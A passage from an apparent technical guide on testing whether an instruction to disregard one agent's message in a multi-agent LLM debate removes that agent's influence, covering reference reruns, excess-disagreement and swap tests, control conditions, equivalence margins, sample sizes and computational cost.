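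The developer then repeats the reference run, perhaps ten times for each question. This is necessary even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to 0. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) resumed coding agents from saved points at temperature 0 without changing anything. One model departed from its original actions in 90 to 96% of cases and another in 50 to 53%. Tiny rounding differences in the server's calculations, which depend on what else it is processing, can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

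Each instructed run also needs its own debate. If the developer holds one debate with Ann and then gives the instruction ten times, all ten answers depend on what Bob said in that debate, whereas the reference answers come from ten different debates. Reusing one transcript gives a fair comparison only if the reference runs use the same transcript with Ann's message deleted.

For each question, the developer now works out how often two answers differ when both come from reference runs, when both come from instructed runs, and when one comes from each. If D is the share of pairs that differ, then

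excess disagreement = D(reference, instructed) − [D(reference, reference) + D(instructed, instructed)] / 2

Suppose Cy picks A, B, C and D in 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the reference runs, and in 20%, 32%, 38% and 10% of the instructed runs. Two reference answers differ 66% of the time, two instructed answers differ 70.3% of the time, and a reference answer differs from an instructed answer 75% of the time. The average of the first two rates is 68.2%, so the excess disagreement is 75 − 68.2 = 6.8 percentage points. If the instruction had worked perfectly, all three rates would be the same and the excess would be zero.

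D(reference, instructed) should be compared with the average of the disagreement among reference runs and the disagreement among instructed runs. Comparing it with the reference runs alone can hide a difference. Suppose Cy picks A in 60% of reference runs and B in the rest, so two reference answers differ 48% of the time. If Cy always picks A under the instruction, an instructed answer differs from a reference answer only 40% of the time, which is less than reference answers differ from each other. But the instructed answers never differ from each other, so the average disagreement within the two sets is 24%, and the excess disagreement is 40 − 24 = 16 points.

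*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses the same logic to check which model an online service is running, by comparing matches between two sets of outputs with matches within each set. For a choice from a fixed list, *AgentProv* (2026) shows that this comparison reduces to the squared distance between the two distributions. The excess disagreement is half that distance:

excess disagreement = ½ × Σ (p − q)²

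where p and q are an option's probabilities in the two conditions and the sum covers all the options.

With only a few runs, chance will produce some excess disagreement. To see how much, the developer can shuffle the labels "reference" and "instructed" among the answers to each question, recalculate the excess, and repeat many times. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) shuffled labels in a similar way in *Wrong but Useful* to test whether single messages affected the model that read them.

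The researchers also show why a developer should retest any questions that seem to reveal a large influence. They picked 73 messages that contained wrong answers but had apparently helped the reader, and ran 20 new trials of each. Only 34 passed the retest, and the average effect was about a third of the original estimate. Selecting the largest effects from noisy data favors results inflated by chance, so the first measurement will usually be too high.

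### The swap test

A developer can also test the instruction without a reference run by changing what Ann said. In one version of the transcript Ann argues for B, and in another she argues for C. Everything else stays the same, including the instruction to disregard her. If Cy's answers depend on which version it read, some of her influence remains.

The argument has to change along with the answer, because a peer's reasoning usually has more influence than its final choice. One way to get a realistic replacement is to sample several messages from Ann's model and use one that reaches a different answer. The swap should also happen before anyone replies to Ann. If Cy has already endorsed Ann's argument for B, changing her message to argue for C makes the conversation inconsistent, and Cy may follow its own earlier reply.

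The developer should also run both versions without the instruction, because if the swap makes no difference there, passing the test doesn't show that the instruction removed any influence. Suppose that without the instruction, Cy picks B 50% of the time when Ann argues for B and 22% when she argues for C, a difference of 28 points. If the figures with the instruction are 32% and 24%, the difference is only 8 points, so the instruction has removed about 71% of the swap's effect.

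*The Trace Is the State* uses mutual information to measure how much an agent's response reveals about which version of an earlier message it received. A value near zero means the agent is ignoring the message's content.

An agent that answered as if Ann had been absent would give the same answers whatever she said, so it would pass the swap test. But an agent can pass without answering as if she had been absent. Suppose Cy picks A 50% of the time without Ann. When told to disregard her, it picks A 30% of the time, whether she argued for B, C or D. Cy passes the swap test, yet it picks A 20 percentage points less often than it would without her. The instruction may have made Cy less likely to keep its first choice, no matter what Ann said.

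When the warning told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, it would have passed a swap test in this way, even though its grades were still too low. *The Trace Is the State* proves a related result about estimating the value of messages. Deleting an agent's message can shift the estimated value of every message the agent might have sent by the same amount. Comparing those messages with each other can't reveal the shift, and detecting it requires a comparison with a case where the message is really absent.

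### Control conditions

Something other than Ann's influence may cause the instructed answers to differ from the reference answers. The following conditions help separate the possible causes.

| Condition | What it helps measure |
|---|---|
| Ask Cy to rethink, without mentioning Ann | The effect of answering again |
| Tell Cy to disregard an agent who never spoke | The effect of a disregard instruction when there is nothing to ignore |
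| Exchange the names on Ann's and Bob's messages | Whether the effect follows the name or the text |
| Replace Ann's message with neutral text of the same length | The effect of having extra text in that place |
| Make Ann right on some questions and wrong on others | Whether good and bad influence are equally easy to remove |
| Let one or several peers give Ann's answer | How the result depends on the rest of the group |

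The silent agent should appear in the list of participants, since an instruction to disregard an unknown name might confuse the model. Suppose Cy changes 17% of its answers when it rethinks, 22% when told to disregard the silent agent, and 30% when told to disregard Ann. Then about 5 percentage points seem to come from the disregard instruction itself and 8 from having a message from Ann to disregard.

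The test needs a separate control for names because Batra and colleagues found that the same text can have a different effect under another label. The control is to swap the names on Ann's and Bob's answers. An instruction to disregard Ann should then remove the influence of the text Bob wrote. If it still works mainly on the text Ann wrote, the model is responding to something other than the label, such as which argument looks weaker.

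The control with neutral text matters because the instructed prompt is longer than the reference prompt. Yang and colleagues ran this control with Gemma on messages that contained wrong answers but had helped the model reading them. Accuracy was 25.5 points higher with the messages than with them deleted, but 20.0 points higher than with neutral text of the same word count, so 5.5 points of the gain apparently came from having any text there.

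A peer's message can also contain something useful even when its answer is wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' problems, about rolling metal, a message gave a formula that works out to the correct 7.00 mm but stated its answer as 1.73 mm. The model that read all five agents' messages was right in 13 of 40 trials, but in none of 20 trials without this message. An instruction that only made the reader reject 1.73 would leave the formula's influence in place. The developer should therefore sort peers by whether their messages help the reader, not just by whether their answers are right.

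The effect of one peer also depends heavily on the others. Hao and colleagues gave agents four peers and controlled how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Changing one peer from wrong to right raised accuracy by 8 points when the other three were wrong, but by 47 when one of them was already right. An instruction tested only with a lone correct peer would therefore have very little influence to remove. If several peers all give Ann's answer, the reference run may produce that answer too, in which case an agent's keeping it would not be evidence that Ann still influences the agent.

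### How close is close enough?

Finding no statistically significant difference between the instructed and reference answers doesn't show that they are the same, because a small test can miss a large difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give an example in which the heart rates of two small groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.28). The data also couldn't show that the difference was less than 3 beats per minute, the threshold below which it wouldn't matter, so the comparison was inconclusive.

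An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference between the two conditions that is large enough to matter. The developer sets a margin, say 5 points of accuracy, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be +5 points or more, and the other whether it could be −5 points or less. If the tests reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the two conditions are equivalent within that margin. Checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 gives the same result.

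Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin in advance. Otherwise a developer could see the results first and then choose a margin wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each comparison would have passed, but warns that this only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. In one comparison, the estimated difference was 0.08 standard deviations, but the data could only rule out differences of about 0.43 or more, so the result was inconclusive. Setting a margin in advance is apparently rare in AI research. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none that used a margin set in advance.

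The right margin depends on what the developer will do with the result. If the developer drops any agent that contributes less than 5 points, an error of 5 points could easily reverse the decision, so a margin of 2 points would be more sensible. A developer who only wants to know whether an agent helps or hurts a lot could accept a margin of 10 points.

The number of questions needed is roughly

n = 8.56 × d / m²

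where d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two conditions is right, and m is the margin, both written as fractions. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. The 8.56 comes from (1.645 + 1.282)². Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which lowers the figure to 6.18, but then the chance of passing is only about 60%, because both one-sided tests have to succeed.

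In the example with 100 questions, d is 0.20. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take 8.56 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 685 questions. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,280, and a margin of 10 points about 170. With 100 questions, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −7.4 to +7.4 points, even though the measured difference is zero. If the true difference is 2 points instead of zero, a margin of 5 points requires about 1,370 questions, because the true difference is only 3 points from the margin.

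Equivalent accuracy still doesn't show that the influence is gone, because errors in opposite directions can cancel no matter how many questions the test includes. The developer should therefore also set a margin for excess disagreement. The true excess can't be negative, so only the upper limit needs testing.

This margin has to be much smaller than the shift in picks it is meant to detect, because the formula squares the differences. If the instruction moves 10% of Cy's picks from A to B on every question, the excess disagreement is 0.10², or 1 point. A complete change of answer on one question in a hundred would give the same average, so a developer should check how the disagreement is spread over the questions before deciding whether it matters.

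Repeating the runs helps a great deal here. Suppose Cy picks one option 80% of the time and a second option 20% of the time on every question, and the instruction works perfectly. With k runs of each kind per question, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = 6.18 × v² × [4 / (k(k − 1)) + 4 / k²] / m²

where v = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a margin of 1 point, two runs of each kind require about 4,750 questions, or 19,000 answers in total. Ten runs of each kind require only about 134 questions, or 2,700 answers. But 134 questions might include just one or two on which the instruction fails completely, so a developer who worries about rare failures needs more questions anyway.

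### What a reference run costs

This test takes many replies because it uses full reruns. In a debate with four agents and three rounds, each reference run takes 12 replies from the three agents other than Ann, including their replies to the final request to rethink. Each instructed run takes 15 replies, 12 for the debate with Ann and 3 afterwards. Ten runs of each kind on 134 questions take about 36,000 replies. An ordinary rerun without Ann takes 9 replies and the instruction takes 3, so the developer saves 6 replies each time the instruction replaces a rerun. The instruction would have to replace about 6,000 reruns to save as many replies as the test used.

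References that need fewer new replies leave some of Ann's influence in place. The table shows how many new replies each reference needs for one run of the same debate, without the final request to rethink.

| Method | New replies | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole debate without Ann | 9 | Nothing from Ann |
| Delete Ann from the first round and regenerate the rest | 6 | The other agents' opening answers, which Ann couldn't have influenced |
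| Freeze the transcript, delete Ann's messages and regenerate the last replies | 3 | Earlier replies that others wrote after reading Ann |
| Delete Ann's messages and recalculate the probability of the existing answer | 0 | The same replies, and the answer itself |

Regenerating everything after the first round looks like a good compromise. It gives the same kind of reference as a full rerun, but keeping the opening answers fixed removes some of the chance variation between runs. According to *The Trace Is the State*, restarting from a transcript is exact only if the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory contents, and decisions about who speaks. A text-only debate usually meets this condition, but a transcript can't restore a website that has changed since the first run.

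Restarting early in a long chain of agents can require many repetitions. *The Trace Is the State* compared alternative opening messages by completing the run four times from each, then checked whether two halves of the data ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the choice of opening message made very little difference to the final result. A near-zero correlation shows that the ranking is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the messages have no effect.

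Deleting Ann's message and keeping the rest of the transcript fixed removes her influence if no other agent read the message. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, five agents wrote their messages independently and a separate model read them all, so deleting one message left no trace of it in the others. In a debate, agents read each other's messages, so the remaining replies may depend on what Ann wrote.

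Gonuguntla shows how far a frozen record can depart from what would really have happened. Gonuguntla replaced one model with another partway through a coding task and let the new model continue. After an early switch, only 3 to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched the new run. Predictions from recorded runs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run succeeded. Replacing a coding agent's model is a bigger change than deleting one message from a debate, so these figures are probably a worst case.

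Reading the same text back into a model can change its answers slightly. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) estimated how much single words affected whether a model solved a math problem, focusing on words where the model had been almost undecided. In 9 to 23% of cases, two identical measurements disagreed about whether the effect was positive, negative or zero. Restarting from the text instead of the model's saved internal state added another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most disagreements involved an estimate of zero, and they largely averaged out, so they matter more for a claim about one answer than for an average over many. A setting that makes the server's calculations independent of other requests eliminated them.

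The approach that needs the least computation generates no new text and only measures how much less likely the existing answer becomes without Ann's message. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up this measurement in three ways. It reuses the model's calculations for all the text before the deleted part, which saves about half the work without changing the result. It deletes whole groups of sentences first, then examines only the groups that matter. It also uses a smaller model from the same family for some or all of the measurements. Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, and 30 times faster than generating the response.

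A developer could test a disregard instruction by applying this method to the answer Cy gave under that instruction. A clear drop would show that Ann's message still supports the answer, but a score near zero wouldn't rule out relayed influence.

Liu and colleagues judged *AttriBoT*'s approximations by how well they identified the few parts of a context with unusually large effects, but a developer testing an instruction needs to know whether a particular effect is close to zero. A smaller model may also follow the instruction better or worse than the larger model it replaces, so its score could reflect its own ability to ignore Ann. Reusing earlier calculations avoids this problem, and a debate has few enough messages that the developer can usually score each one with the model that wrote the answer.
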